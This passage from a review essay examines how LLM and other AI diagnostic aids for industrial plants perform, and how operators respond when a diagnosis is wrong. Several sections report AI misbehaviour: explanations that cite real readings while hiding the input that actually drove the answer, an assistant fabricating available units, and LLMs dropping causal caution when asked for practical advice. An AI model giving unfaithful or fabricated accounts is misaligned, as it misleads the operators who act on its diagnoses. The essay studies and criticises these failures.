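### Instructions, reasoning effort and better evidence

Kim then told the LLMs to decide which diagnosis the evidence supported better and not to defer automatically to either source. Harmful acceptances fell from 15 to 6, but missed corrections rose from 140 to 161, and accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.1%. When the prompt also reminded each LLM of its own first answer, harmful acceptances fell to zero, but missed corrections rose to 215 and accuracy fell to 72.2%. Both prompts made the LLMs less likely to change their first answers but did not improve their accuracy.

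The wording of the original prompt may have contributed. It described the specialist's label as a suggestion from an "external diagnostic advisor" and as "not itself physical evidence", and it gave no track record for the advisor. Kim accepts that this may have led the LLMs to discount the label. An obvious next test would be to tell the LLMs how often the specialist is right, and for which faults.

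More reasoning helped only a little. The main test used a low reasoning setting, and Kim repeated it at a high setting with four of the LLMs. Accuracy rose by 5.2 points when the LLMs worked alone but by only 2.2 points when they had the specialist's label, and the interval for that smaller gain includes zero. They still missed about half of the available corrections.

Better evidence had a clearer effect, at least on bearings. Damage in a bearing produces a pulse each time a ball rolls over it, and the pulse frequency depends on whether the outer ring, the inner ring or a ball is damaged. Kim described the same recordings from Case Western Reserve University in two ways. The generic description gave the energy in broad frequency bands and some statistics on the signal's shape. The other gave the strength of the signal at the frequency of each possible fault and explained which fault each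 frequency indicates. In one recording, damage to the outer ring should appear at 107.3 Hz, and the signal had a peak at 108.4 Hz more than 23 times as strong as the background.

Kim then told the LLMs that an engineer suspected a different, wrong fault. The comparison used only cases that an LLM had first diagnosed correctly from both descriptions, which left only 14 to 36 cases per LLM. With the generic description, the LLMs switched to a wrong answer in 34.1% of these cases on average, after subtracting the errors that appeared on a simple repeat. With the fault-specific description, they switched in 9.5%. Six of the seven LLMs switched less often with the fault-specific description, and GLM-5.3 stayed at 21.4%.

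The fault-specific description contained more information, so layout alone does not explain the improvement. When Kim only regrouped the Tennessee Eastman measurements by section of the plant, the LLMs switched about as often as before. Fault-specific evidence can also make LLMs report faults in healthy equipment. On another set of bearings, it cut the share of damaged bearings that LLMs called healthy from 48.3% to 0.6%, but raised the false-alarm rate on healthy ones from 26.1% to 87.5%.

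The other results are less decisive. Kim made 22 comparisons on two of the bearing datasets in which the specialist had made enough errors for a fair test. An LLM given the specialist's label did clearly better than the better of its two sources in one comparison, clearly worse in three, and not clearly different in the other 18. On the etching machine, wrong advice overturned 6 of 23 correct answers.

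Kim worked alone and has not yet released the analysis code. The main test covers only five faults, all simulated. Kim chose the specialist from two candidates partly because it and the LLMs were often right on different cases. The perfect chooser's 9.4-point lead over the specialist may therefore not carry over to other plants. With the other candidate, the LLMs still ended 5.7 points below the better source. No people took part, and the LLMs returned only a label, so the test measured which diagnosis the LLMs chose, not the explanation an operator would read.

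### Convincing reasons for the wrong fault

*FaultExplainer* (Khan, Nahar and colleagues, 2024) used a statistical detector to find the six variables that contributed most to an alarm. It then gave these and a description of the Tennessee Eastman plant to OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1-preview, which wrote an explanation. The detector missed 4 of the 15 faults completely, so the LLM had no alarm to explain for those faults.

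For the other 11 faults, each LLM picked the three most likely causes from a list of 15. GPT-4o included the right cause in 7 cases and o1-preview in 9, counting a fault that looks nearly identical in the data as correct. An operator in a hurry may act on the first cause an LLM lists, which was right in only 4 cases for GPT-4o and 5 for o1-preview. Without a list to choose from, both LLMs named the correct cause or a related one for 8 of the 11 faults, but accepting related causes is a looser standard.

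In one run, the temperature of feed C was fluctuating, but none of the six variables measured it. o1-preview wrongly diagnosed a slow decline in the reaction, perhaps from an ageing catalyst. According to its explanation, the reactor was converting less material, so the control system was adding more of feed A and using more steam to remove what had not reacted. This explanation accounted for all six variables.

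GPT-4o's diagnosis of the same fault was a loss of feed A, although the data showed feed A up by 43.63%. Its suggested explanation was that the control system was compensating for a "perceived loss". A careful reader could spot that problem without checking any screens. The wrong diagnosis from o1-preview was harder to catch, even though o1-preview was better at reasoning.

o1-preview also claimed to explain all six variables when it correctly diagnosed a pressure loss, and again when it mistook a real decline in the reaction for a shortage of feed D. An account that fits every symptom is therefore weak evidence for a diagnosis if someone else chose the symptoms. Newer LLMs reason much better than these two, but no LLM can read a temperature that the software before it left out.

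### What the industrial benchmarks show

*FailureSensorIQ* (Constantinides, Patel and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, based on international standards for machine monitoring. Each question is about either which sensor would reveal a given failure or which failure a given sensor could reveal. The questions cover ten kinds of machine, including pumps, turbines and transformers.

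OpenAI's o1 answered 60.4% of the 2,667 single-answer questions correctly. Three human experts averaged 60.20% on a sample of 80 questions, and the best scored 66.19%. The apparent tie is uncertain because the experts agreed only moderately with one another, so some questions may not have one clear answer.

The LLMs' knowledge was also fragile. On the *FailureSensorIQ leaderboard*, o1 scored 49.76% on altered versions of the questions, and it answered both the original and altered versions correctly only 44.17% of the time. With ten options per question, its score fell to 5.74%, below the 10% expected from picking one at random. The prompt did not say that only one option was right, and o1 chose almost four on average. Even so, its choices included the correct option only 41% of the time.

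These scores are a poor guide to current LLMs because the leaderboard only ranks models from 2025 or earlier. The top model, o3-mini, averages 57.17. In *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring*, Damarla and Zhu (2026) found that extra training on such questions substantially improved Qwen2.5-7B, a small downloadable LLM. This matters for plants that cannot send data to an outside service.

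Another benchmark, *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), tests agents on longer jobs. It has 141 tasks about chillers and air-handling units, with sensor data, failure records and 11 years of work orders. One task is to forecast the energy use of a chiller that had been off for days, so the right response is that there is not enough data. A system that writes diagnoses also needs to be able to decline when it lacks enough data.

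The website article *AssetOpsBench sets new standards for AI in industrial asset management* reports that the best model, identified as GPT-4 and now far out of date, completed 65% of tasks. Patel and colleagues also mention 42 tasks from live deployments, with more than 90% correctness verified by an expert, but they have not published those tasks. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) describes a larger version of the benchmark, with 467 tasks, and reports that failures cluster where an agent must count across documents, combine several data sources or work out how pieces of equipment are connected. Tracing a flood of alarms to one pump requires at least the last two.

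Newer models have also struggled in a related field. Hugging Face's *ITBench-AA* tests whether agents can find the root cause of computer-system failures, and the top score was 47%, by Claude Opus 4.7. Models lost points when they found the right cause but also listed some of its symptoms as causes. A control-room operator given a diagnosis with this error would still have to separate the cause from some of the alarms it triggered.

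### Five kinds of plausible error

A wrong diagnosis can be plausible in several ways, some easier for a reader to catch than others. The examples in the table are invented, but several resemble cases from the tests above.

| Error | Industrial example | Could a reader detect it from the text alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Right symptoms, wrong cause | The text correctly reports falling cooling-water flow and blames the pump, but the flow meter is drifting. | Only if the text also mentions a reading that does not fit, such as a normal water temperature |
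| Wrong label, explained well | A specialist model reports a sticking valve in a healthy plant, and the LLM describes how such a valve disturbs the temperature. | No |
| Correct label, unfaithful reason | The LLM correctly names a damaged bearing because a technician's note suggested it, but cites only the vibration pattern. | No |
| Invented reading or procedure | The text quotes a motor current that no sensor measured, or a shutdown procedure the plant does not have. | Only if the reader knows the plant well enough to notice |
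| Different answer on a repeat | The same data produce "failing pump" at the first request and "clogged filter" at the second. | No, because each text looks complete |

Errors about the cause are hard to spot because the readings cited in the diagnosis are real and match the operator's screen. LLMs may also be less cautious about causes when someone wants advice. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four LLMs business data that showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. They acknowledged this limit in at least 91.7% of answers to academic questions, but in at most 18.3% of answers to requests for practical advice. When asked to reconsider the causal relationship, they became cautious again in most cases. Okumura did not test plant data, but operators nearly always ask for practical advice.

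Even checking the plant data may not reveal that a reason is unfaithful, because the stated reason can be true. The bearing in the table does vibrate as the text describes. This causes trouble later, when a technician's note is wrong and the LLM again follows the note while citing the vibration.

One way to test for faithfulness is to change a single input and see whether the answer changes. Kim's bearing test kept the vibration data the same and added only the engineer's suspicion. If an LLM that switched its answer had justified the new one by the vibration data alone, its explanation would have been unfaithful.

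Specialist models have the same problem in a milder form. In *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026) applied two methods that estimate how much each measurement contributed to a neural network's diagnosis of Tennessee Eastman faults. The methods usually ranked the same measurements as most important, but when they differed, one seemed to come closer to the true cause. That method's explanation is then more useful to an engineer, but not necessarily a more accurate account of how the network reached its diagnosis, since the network may have relied on a distant side effect of the fault. If an LLM receives only one method's results, its written explanation won't show that the methods disagreed.

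Asking a model twice can reveal inconsistent answers, but the model can also repeat a wrong one. In one of Kim's runs, the ratio between two feeds had changed, but Qwen 3.8 diagnosed a loss of feed A. It gave the same diagnosis when asked again, and again after the specialist had supplied the correct one.

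## Do diagnostic aids improve operators' decisions?

Researchers test whether a model's diagnoses help by giving people similar problems with and without the aid and comparing the results. The model's error rate when working alone does not settle the question, because an aid that is wrong one time in four can still be useful to an operator who would otherwise be wrong more often, or who notices most of its mistakes.

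These experiments mostly show that aids make people faster. There is much less evidence that aids help people reach the right answer more often. The participants were students, managers, office staff and security analysts, and none of the experiments gave an LLM's fault diagnosis to working plant operators. The aids with the best results in process control filter information or display short instructions rather than writing free text. LLM assistants have a more mixed record.

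### Short instructions in a simulated plant

The best result for accuracy comes from a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues, which Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) summarise in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*. Nuclear plants have written procedures for abnormal events, and operators must work out which one applies. Hsieh and colleagues built an aid that uses a database of symptoms to filter out irrelevant information. In a test with 32 graduate students, the aid cut both errors and decision time by 25% and raised accuracy by 18%. The students' mental workload also fell.

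Choosing the right procedure is close to making a diagnosis, so this is good evidence that an aid can improve one. Hsieh and colleagues did not measure how well the students understood the state of the plant, but a later experiment did. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, describe how 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. They worked in four groups:

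- Group 1 had unprioritised alarms and paper procedures.
- Group 2 had prioritised alarms and paper procedures.
- Group 3 had prioritised alarms and procedures on screen.
- Group 4 had the same as group 3, plus an AI system that recommended actions.

After an hour of training, each participant handled three faults. In the first, the pressure controller of the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the nitrogen supply failed, and the backup took two minutes to start. In the third, a temperature controller failed. The participant could not repair it from the control room, so they had to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating in the meantime.

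The AI was not an LLM. Its main part was an influence diagram, a graph that stores how readings, faults, actions and outcomes affect one another's probabilities. It detects a fault by looking for readings that do not belong together:

conflict = log [P(reading 1) × P(reading 2) × … ÷ P(all the readings together)]

A positive value means that the readings occur together less often than they would if unrelated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that automatic control is on 95% of the time and the nitrogen flow is low 5% of the time, but both happen at once only 0.5% of the time. The ratio is 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 0.005 = 9.5, and its logarithm is positive, so the system reports an anomaly. It then tests possible faults. If adding "control valve failure" to the readings makes the value negative, that fault accounts for the conflict and becomes the diagnosis.

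The system next predicts the plant's state for ten minutes ahead and looks for the actions with the lowest expected cost, which is the sum of each possible outcome's cost multiplied by its probability. A tank explosion counts as about $1 million. A second program, trained by trial and error, turns a recommended range into a single value. For the first fault, the diagram gave a recommended range of 4 to 7 m³/h for the nitrogen flow, and the second program set it to 5.6. Participants saw the fault, its possible consequences and a few steps to take.

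*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) compares the 23 people who had only the on-screen procedures with the 25 who also had the AI. The table shows average times for the first step of the procedure and for the corrective action.

| Fault | First step, no AI | First step, with AI | Correction, no AI | Correction, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
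| Tank pressure controller | 276 s | 107 s | 339 s | 259 s |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 s | 63 s | 361 s | 155 s |
| Temperature controller | 190 s | 117 s | 788 s | 680 s |

The AI group was faster on average in all six comparisons. Three of the differences were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them. These were in the first step for both tank faults and the correction for the nitrogen fault. The AI group was not significantly faster on the temperature fault, the most complex of the three.

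Saving more than three minutes on a falling tank pressure is a real benefit. But all these results measure speed, including the overall performance rating, which depended on how quickly participants cleared the alarm. They do not show whether anyone understood the fault better. Mietkiewicz and colleagues also built the AI's model around the three faults in the test, so it was more likely to be right than it would be in a plant where anything can fail. Two of the researchers worked for Hugin Expert, whose software runs the diagram.

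### Workload and awareness of the plant

Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the AI reduced workload, but their evidence for this is weak. They used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on six aspects of workload, including mental demand, time pressure and effort. The overall score did not differ significantly between the groups, and the only aspect that did was frustration, which was lower with the AI. Heart rates were also somewhat lower with the AI, but that difference was borderline.

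The researchers tested participants' awareness of the plant's state by asking them, during each fault, what was happening and what they expected to happen next. The AI group scored significantly lower overall, but in a questionnaire afterwards the two groups rated their own awareness about the same. People who understood less therefore did not seem to realise it, which is a reason to distrust surveys in which operators say that an aid keeps them well informed.

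Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that participants relied too much on the AI, while those who followed the procedures took longer but learned more about the situation. The design of the aid probably contributed, because the AI listed only the necessary actions and left out the troubleshooting that starts a normal procedure. Leaving this step out saves time, but operators find out what is wrong by troubleshooting.

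Other work from the same project does not settle the question. Abbas and colleagues analysed 47 participants on the same simulator. They report in their abstract that awareness increased, but warn in their introduction that it may fall.

### Participants who ignored the AI

Many people in group 4 hardly used the AI. Amazu and colleagues observed that many preferred the on-screen procedures, and that some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to follow a full procedure. Several did not notice its suggestions at first. Others tried to follow both the AI and the procedure, got confused when the two seemed to conflict, and stopped using the AI.

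The times therefore average together people who followed the AI and people who did not. They measure the effect of making an AI available, which is what a plant would be buying, but not how much the AI helps someone who follows it.

Participants ignored advice from the supervisor as well as from the AI. During the temperature fault, the supervisor told them to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone, but none did because other alarms kept distracting them. Prioritising the alarms helped without any AI. Group 1, whose alarms were not prioritised, took longer to react than the other groups and sometimes picked the wrong procedure first. A plant with a badly organised alarm list could fix the list before paying for written diagnoses.

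### Earlier alarms, but no better diagnoses

In the formaldehyde experiment, the AI named the fault and the remedy, so the participants' own diagnoses played little part. Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*, tested an aid that leaves the diagnosis to the person. Their system, Early Warning, predicts which alarms are about to go off and displays them about 28 seconds early on average.

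Sixty-one chemical engineering students monitored a simulated distillation unit and chose the cause of each fault from a list. Each student diagnosed two faults with Early Warning and two without it, not counting practice. A correct cause scored 1, and a wrong cause in the right part of the unit scored 0.5.

The students took an average of 124 seconds to reach a diagnosis with Early Warning and 144 seconds without it. Their average accuracy was 0.648 with the warnings and 0.701 without them, a difference small enough to be chance. Adhitya and colleagues point out that the warnings gave students the same information, only sooner, so they probably reasoned the same way and reached the same conclusions. Hsieh's nuclear aid gave its users a link they lacked between symptoms and the right procedure, which may be why it improved accuracy and Early Warning did not.

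The warnings affected stronger and weaker students differently. The 21 highest scorers were right 94% of the time, by the same scoring, with or without the warnings, and they answered faster with them. Among the 20 lowest scorers, accuracy fell from 46% without the warnings to 29% with them. Mouse clicks showed that the warnings had directed these students to more relevant readings, but the students did not know how to interpret them. This comparison rests on only 40 diagnoses in each condition, and Adhitya and colleagues formed the groups after seeing the scores. Still, it suggests that an aid that speeds up a competent operator could lead a weak one to a wrong diagnosis sooner. More than 77% of all the students found the early warnings helpful.

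### An LLM chat against a dashboard

The closest test of LLM text in industry is *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), which compared a chat assistant with a dashboard. The participants were 134 managers recruited online through Prolific. Two thirds worked in manufacturing, and most were responsible for operations or production. They were not control-room operators, and they made decisions from factory records without controlling a live process.

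About half the managers could ask GPT-4o questions, and it looked up machine signals, alarms and maintenance records before answering. The others used a dashboard with charts and filters for the same data, which Figliè and colleagues had generated to resemble a year of real factory readings. Everyone did three increasingly difficult tasks. The first was to find the day with the lowest consumption, and the later ones required combining more information.

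| Task | Accuracy with chat | Accuracy with dashboard | Time with chat | Time with dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 0.933 | 0.857 | 81 s | 118 s |
| Middle | 0.866 | 0.827 | 209 s | 181 s |
| Hardest | 0.470 | 0.502 | 380 s | 339 s |

Across the three tasks combined, neither accuracy nor time differed significantly between the two interfaces. The chat's lead in accuracy shrank significantly from the easiest task to the hardest, but it is unclear whether that lead was reliable to begin with. Figliè and colleagues report an interval for the easiest task that excludes zero (0.019 to 0.134), but write elsewhere that no difference within a single task was significant. The time saved on the easiest task was clear, while the delays on the other two could be due to chance.

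The better argument for the chat is that the managers found the work less demanding with it, although the difference had shrunk by more than half by the hardest task. Figliè and colleagues suggest that a chat saves people from having to navigate the screens, but that harder tasks require them to compare several values, which a dashboard keeps in view. In a chat, the user has to remember earlier answers or scroll back to them.

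Part of the time saving may not carry over to a control room. Of the 64 managers who used the chat, 29 pasted in some of the task wording, and they finished about 59 seconds faster on average than those who did not. An operator facing an unexplained alarm has no written question to paste and must first decide what to ask.

The chat may be most helpful to managers who rate their own data skills as low. In that group, accuracy was 0.124 higher with the chat than with the dashboard. Managers with medium or high ratings showed no reliable difference. This finding is tentative and needs further research, because the comparison Figliè and colleagues had planned, between high and low skills, was not significant.

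Figliè and colleagues also asked the managers how willing they would be to act on the information they had received. Chat and dashboard users were about equally willing to act on that information alone. If another tool had confirmed it, chat users were more willing to act on it than dashboard users. This is sensible, but the managers were only stating their intentions in a questionnaire. The researchers did not measure how often people accepted a wrong answer from the chat.

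The accuracy scores also need some caution, because they measure agreement with the researchers' own solutions, and the harder tasks had more than one defensible answer. A model newer than GPT-4o would probably do better on the hardest task, but people would still have to compare values across a conversation.

### An LLM assistant that took attention away

An operator in an alarm flood has less time to read than these managers did. No experiment on a process plant shows how LLM text affects operators under that kind of pressure, but a defence experiment gives some indication. Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, had ten employees of the simulation company CAE, none with military experience, protect a secure site from intruders and other threats. They directed a drone, a patrol boat and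 guards, while an LLM assistant suggested the next step and answered questions.

Each person worked with and without the assistant, at two levels of difficulty. The easy version had five threats in ten minutes, one at a time, while the hard version had 14 that could overlap.

Eye tracking showed that people spent about 20% of their time looking at the assistant, which left less time for watching the site. In the hard version, they sent someone to investigate 83.6% of the threats without the assistant and 67.1% with it. The share of threats they fully resolved was about the same (42.1% without the assistant and 41.4% with it). Response times did not improve, and workload tended to be higher with the assistant, though not significantly.

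Most of the suggestions seemed credible to the researchers, so bad advice is probably not the main explanation. The text was dense, and participants had to divide their attention between it and the simulation. They typed only about one real question per session. Some of the assistant's output was also fabricated, and in one case it confirmed that more armed units were available when there was only one.

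The study had only ten participants, who were new to the task, and Price and colleagues admit that the interface was unrefined. Even so, the drop in investigated threats was large. A written diagnosis in a control room would similarly divert attention, since operators can't watch the process while reading.

### Microsoft's trial with security analysts

Professionals took part in a much larger experiment, also outside process control. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works at Microsoft, tested the company's own AI agent for sorting suspicious emails that employees report. The agent labels each email malicious or harmless, explains why, and puts the malicious ones at the top of the queue. The 167 participants, all security analysts from outside Microsoft, each judged 25 emails. One group saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, another received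 the emails in the agent's order without knowing that the agent had sorted them, and a control group worked without the agent.

Bono reports that the agent let analysts find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This calculation assumes that analysts never open an email the agent has cleared, but in the experiment they judged all 25 emails. Depending on the scenario, this assumption accounts for 78% to 87% of the gain, and the verdicts and explanations account for the rest. Analysts who saw the verdicts took about as long to get through the full queue as the control group did.

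Most of the 6.5-fold gain therefore comes from giving people less to decide. That can be worthwhile, and could also reduce an alarm flood, but people no longer check anything the machine leaves out. The factor of 6.5 also applies only if the agent makes no mistakes. It falls to 3.1 with a less accurate agent and more malicious emails in the queue.

The verdicts did change what analysts decided. When the agent correctly cleared a harmless email, analysts who saw the verdict judged the email correctly 86% of the time, compared with 65% in the control group. In each queue, Bono had also planted one malicious email that the agent wrongly cleared. Analysts who saw that verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. The agent's "malicious" verdicts, right or wrong, made no significant difference.

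At these rates, in a queue of 25 emails of which the agent cleared 19 correctly and one wrongly, each analyst would raise about four fewer false alarms and miss 0.3 more attacks on average. An office might accept that trade-off, but it could easily be a bad one in a chemical plant, where a missed fault can do far more harm than an unnecessary check. The analysts also knew that about 95% of the agent's clearances were right, which gave them good reason to follow the agent but did not help them recognise which clearances were wrong.

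### Who benefits, and how

The table sets the measured effects side by side. "No clear change" means that any difference was not statistically significant.

| Aid | Who used it | Writes free text? | Speed | Workload | Accuracy or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear procedure finder | 32 graduate students | No | Faster | Lower | More accurate |
| Formaldehyde-plant AI | 48 people, mostly students | No | Faster on two of three faults | No clear change overall | Not measured apart from speed |
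| Early Warning | 61 students | No | Faster | Not reported | No clear change |
| LLM chat | 134 industrial managers | Yes | Faster on the easiest task | Lower | No clear change overall |
| Defence assistant | 10 company staff | Yes | No clear change | No clear change overall | Fewer threats investigated, as many resolved |
| Phishing agent | 167 security analysts | Yes | No clear change over the full queue | Not reported | Fewer false alarms, more missed attacks when the agent was wrong |

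The best-supported benefit of diagnostic aids is speed, and the evidence is strongest for students using aids without free text on faults the designers had prepared for. There is also good evidence that chat reduces workload for managers looking up simple facts. The evidence for better accuracy comes mainly from the nuclear experiment. In the phishing trial, professionals also made better decisions when the machine was right, but they missed more phishing attempts when it wrongly judged them safe.

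Diagnostic aids could help experienced operators either more or less than they helped all these groups. Experienced operators know their plant, so they have less to gain from being told the likely cause, but they should also be better at noticing a wrong one. The strong students in the Early Warning experiment got faster without losing accuracy, which is encouraging for experienced operators.

Power grids would be a natural place to study this question, since some control room operators already work with AI recommendations. Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster report in *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support* that the grid operator TenneT has a tool called GridOptions in its control room. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), GridOptions offers operators several plans for relieving an overloaded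 part of the grid, and the use of such tools in control rooms is "still in its infancy". Both publications discuss how to design cooperation between operators and AI, but neither measures whether operators decide better with the tool.

In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) describe a way to measure whether such aids improve grid operators' decisions. They record how long an operator takes to deal with the possible loss of a piece of equipment, how many changes the operator makes to the grid, and how far the grid then exceeds its limits. They also collect heart-rate data, a trust questionnaire and an interview. They tried the method with one pilot participant, using a neural network that recommends actions without explaining them in prose.

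## What do operators do when the diagnosis is wrong?

Many people follow a wrong diagnosis, even after training and an explicit warning to check it, though none of the studies described here tested plant operators. In most experiments on one simulated process, between a fifth and three quarters of the engineering students accepted a wrong diagnosis from an aid that had been right until then. Some never opened the readings that contradicted the aid, and others opened them but missed what they meant. Pathologists and pilots have made similar mistakes, in studies that are harder to interpret.

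### A simulator that records every check

The simulated process is AutoCAMS, a model of a spacecraft's life-support system. It keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits, and the participant supervises it much as an operator supervises a plant. The oxygen and nitrogen supplies can develop nine faults, such as a blocked valve, a leak or a defective sensor.

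When a fault occurs, a master alarm lights up and a clock starts. The participant has to find the cause and order the matching repair. The repair takes 60 seconds, and in the meantime the participant controls the affected subsystem by hand. If the participant orders the wrong repair, the alarm stays red. Participants also have to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon that appears about twice a minute, so they can't give the fault their full attention.

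AutoCAMS hides most of its readings, which makes it useful for studying how people check. To see a tank level, a flow rate or a trend graph, the participant has to click on it, and the reading disappears again after ten seconds. The computer logs every click. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, worked out in advance what a person must look at to confirm or rule out each diagnosis. The simplest faults need two readings and the moderately complex ones three or four. The most complex need two readings and two control actions, because similar faults can only be told apart by how the system responds. The score for each fault is then:

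share checked = necessary checks made before the first repair order ÷ necessary checks for that fault

A student who opens three of the four necessary readings scores 75%, however many other readings they open. The score records what the student opened, which is more than most studies of reliance record, but not whether they understood it.

### The aid's first mistake

In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, 56 engineering students spent a 4.5-hour session learning to diagnose every fault by hand. The researchers then divided them into four groups of 14. One group continued without help. The other three had aids that named the fault in a short message, and the aids differed in how much of the response they automated.

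| What the aid did | Average time to identify a fault when the aid was right | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Named the fault | 28.3 s | 6 of 14 |
| Named the fault and listed the actions to take | 28.5 s | 7 of 14 |
| Named the fault, listed the actions and carried them out once the student agreed | 20.9 s | 5 of 14 |

Each aid gave 18 correct diagnoses over two hours. During that time, students with an aid ordered the right repair almost every time, compared with 91% for the group without one, and found the work less demanding. When the aid then misdiagnosed a fault for the first time, 18 of the 42 students with an aid (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it was not especially hard to diagnose.

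The researchers had told the students that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. While the aid was right, the students completed 93.5% of the necessary checks on average. The share fell from 97.6% for the simplest faults to 91.1% for the most complex, mainly because students with the most automated aid skipped the extra control actions. Over the two hours, students also stopped opening readings that were useful but not strictly necessary. Manzey and colleagues consider this a sensible way to save effort, and it did no harm as long as the students still looked at the essential readings.

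Checking made surprisingly little difference to who followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 18 students who followed it, 7 had skipped a necessary check, but the other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong.

### Looking without seeing

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick proposed two explanations for commission errors. People may fail to look for evidence that would confirm or contradict the machine, or they may see contrary evidence and discount it because the machine has given an answer. The time the 11 students spent on each reading suggested that the second explanation did not fit them, although it had seemed to at first. Students who caught the mistake looked at each reading for longer than they had before, as people do when something seems wrong, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual.

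A second experiment, with 88 other engineering students, tested this directly. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey first reported it in 2010 in *Misuse of automation*. All the students had the most automated aid. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and the student then had to report which readings they had opened and how those readings related to one another.

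Eleven of the 88 followed the wrong diagnosis:

- Six had not made all the necessary checks.
- Four had made them all but could not correctly report what they had seen.
- One had made them all and reported the contradiction correctly, but could not clearly explain why he had followed the aid anyway.

Three of the four who misreported the evidence said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right. The flow had been much lower than normal. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only 4 could not recall all the readings they had checked.

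In the pump example, such an operator would read that pump P-201 is failing, open the water temperature reading as trained, and close it without noticing that it is normal. An auditor relying on screen logs would conclude that the operator had checked the diagnosis properly.

The evidence for looking without seeing is suggestive but comes from very few people. The students also answered the questions after they had accepted the diagnosis, so some may have read the flow correctly and then remembered it as the value that fitted their decision. The viewing times in the first experiment make inattention more likely, but they can't rule out misremembering.

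Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review attributes complacency and most automation bias to attention. Busy people may stop opening the readings of a process that a machine seems to be handling, or may keep opening them out of habit while thinking about something else. Manzey and colleagues add a feedback loop in which each correct diagnosis raises trust, higher trust leads to less checking, and the lighter checking seems justified if nothing goes wrong.

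Their own results support only part of this loop. If trust built up over many correct diagnoses made people careless, more students should have followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after 5. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, 3 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones, and 6 of 22 did after 5, a difference that may well be due to chance. Either carelessness takes much longer than an afternoon to develop, or a few correct diagnoses are enough to cause it.

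Seeing an earlier wrong diagnosis had a much clearer effect. Of the 44 students who had received one at the start of the session, only 2 followed the later wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the other 44. In the longer sessions, students' trust ratings dropped after the early wrong diagnosis and took about 20 correct ones to recover. These students checked 97.4% of the necessary readings, and their checking stayed high throughout, compared with 92.0% for students who had not seen an early wrong diagnosis. Training experiments on the same simulator use this effect.

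### Wrong advice and missing advice

An aid can also fail by giving no diagnosis. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared wrong and missing diagnoses in a simulation of environmental process control. The aid worked perfectly for several trials. Then it gave one group a wrong diagnosis and another group none, while a control group worked unaided from the start.

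While the aid worked, it made diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduced workload. When it failed, a wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy much more than a missing one. People whose aid had disappeared took longer and lost a little accuracy, but unlike people given a wrong diagnosis, they knew they had to find the cause themselves.

This is a reason to let systems that write diagnoses decline to give one. An LLM that reports that the data do not identify a cause will probably do less harm than one that guesses. Wickens and colleagues similarly recommend that an aid show lower confidence when conditions are uncertain. This advantage holds only if the operator already knows there is a fault, because when no alarm has sounded, the operator cannot tell from the aid's silence whether the plant is healthy.

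In the last part of their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues also took the aid away from everyone. The students diagnosed faults by hand as accurately as before they used it, and somewhat faster. Those whose aid had carried out the actions for them kept oxygen within its limits slightly less well than at the start, while the other two aided groups had improved. This fits Bainbridge's warning that people lose the skills they do not practise, though the decline was in controlling the system rather than in diagnosing faults. The students had used the aid for only two hours, so the experiment can't show how years of use would affect an operator's diagnostic skill.

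Researchers disagree about how much an aid should do. In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, a 2021 talk, Wickens says that the more of a job an aid takes over, the more it helps when it works and the worse people do when it fails. A 2001 experiment on pilots by Sarter and Schroeder, which Manzey and colleagues describe, fits this pattern. The pilots had to deal with ice on either the wings or the tail. One aid identified the icing, and another also recommended a response. Both aids improved decisions when they were right. When they were wrong, the pilots did worse than with no aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that the advice was false. They did worst with the aid that recommended a response.

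The AutoCAMS results do not show this difference, since the most automated aid misled the fewest students. But with only 14 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. It also shows that limiting an aid to diagnosis does not in itself keep people from being misled, because 6 of the 14 students whose aid only named the fault followed its wrong diagnosis.

### Students after a night without sleep

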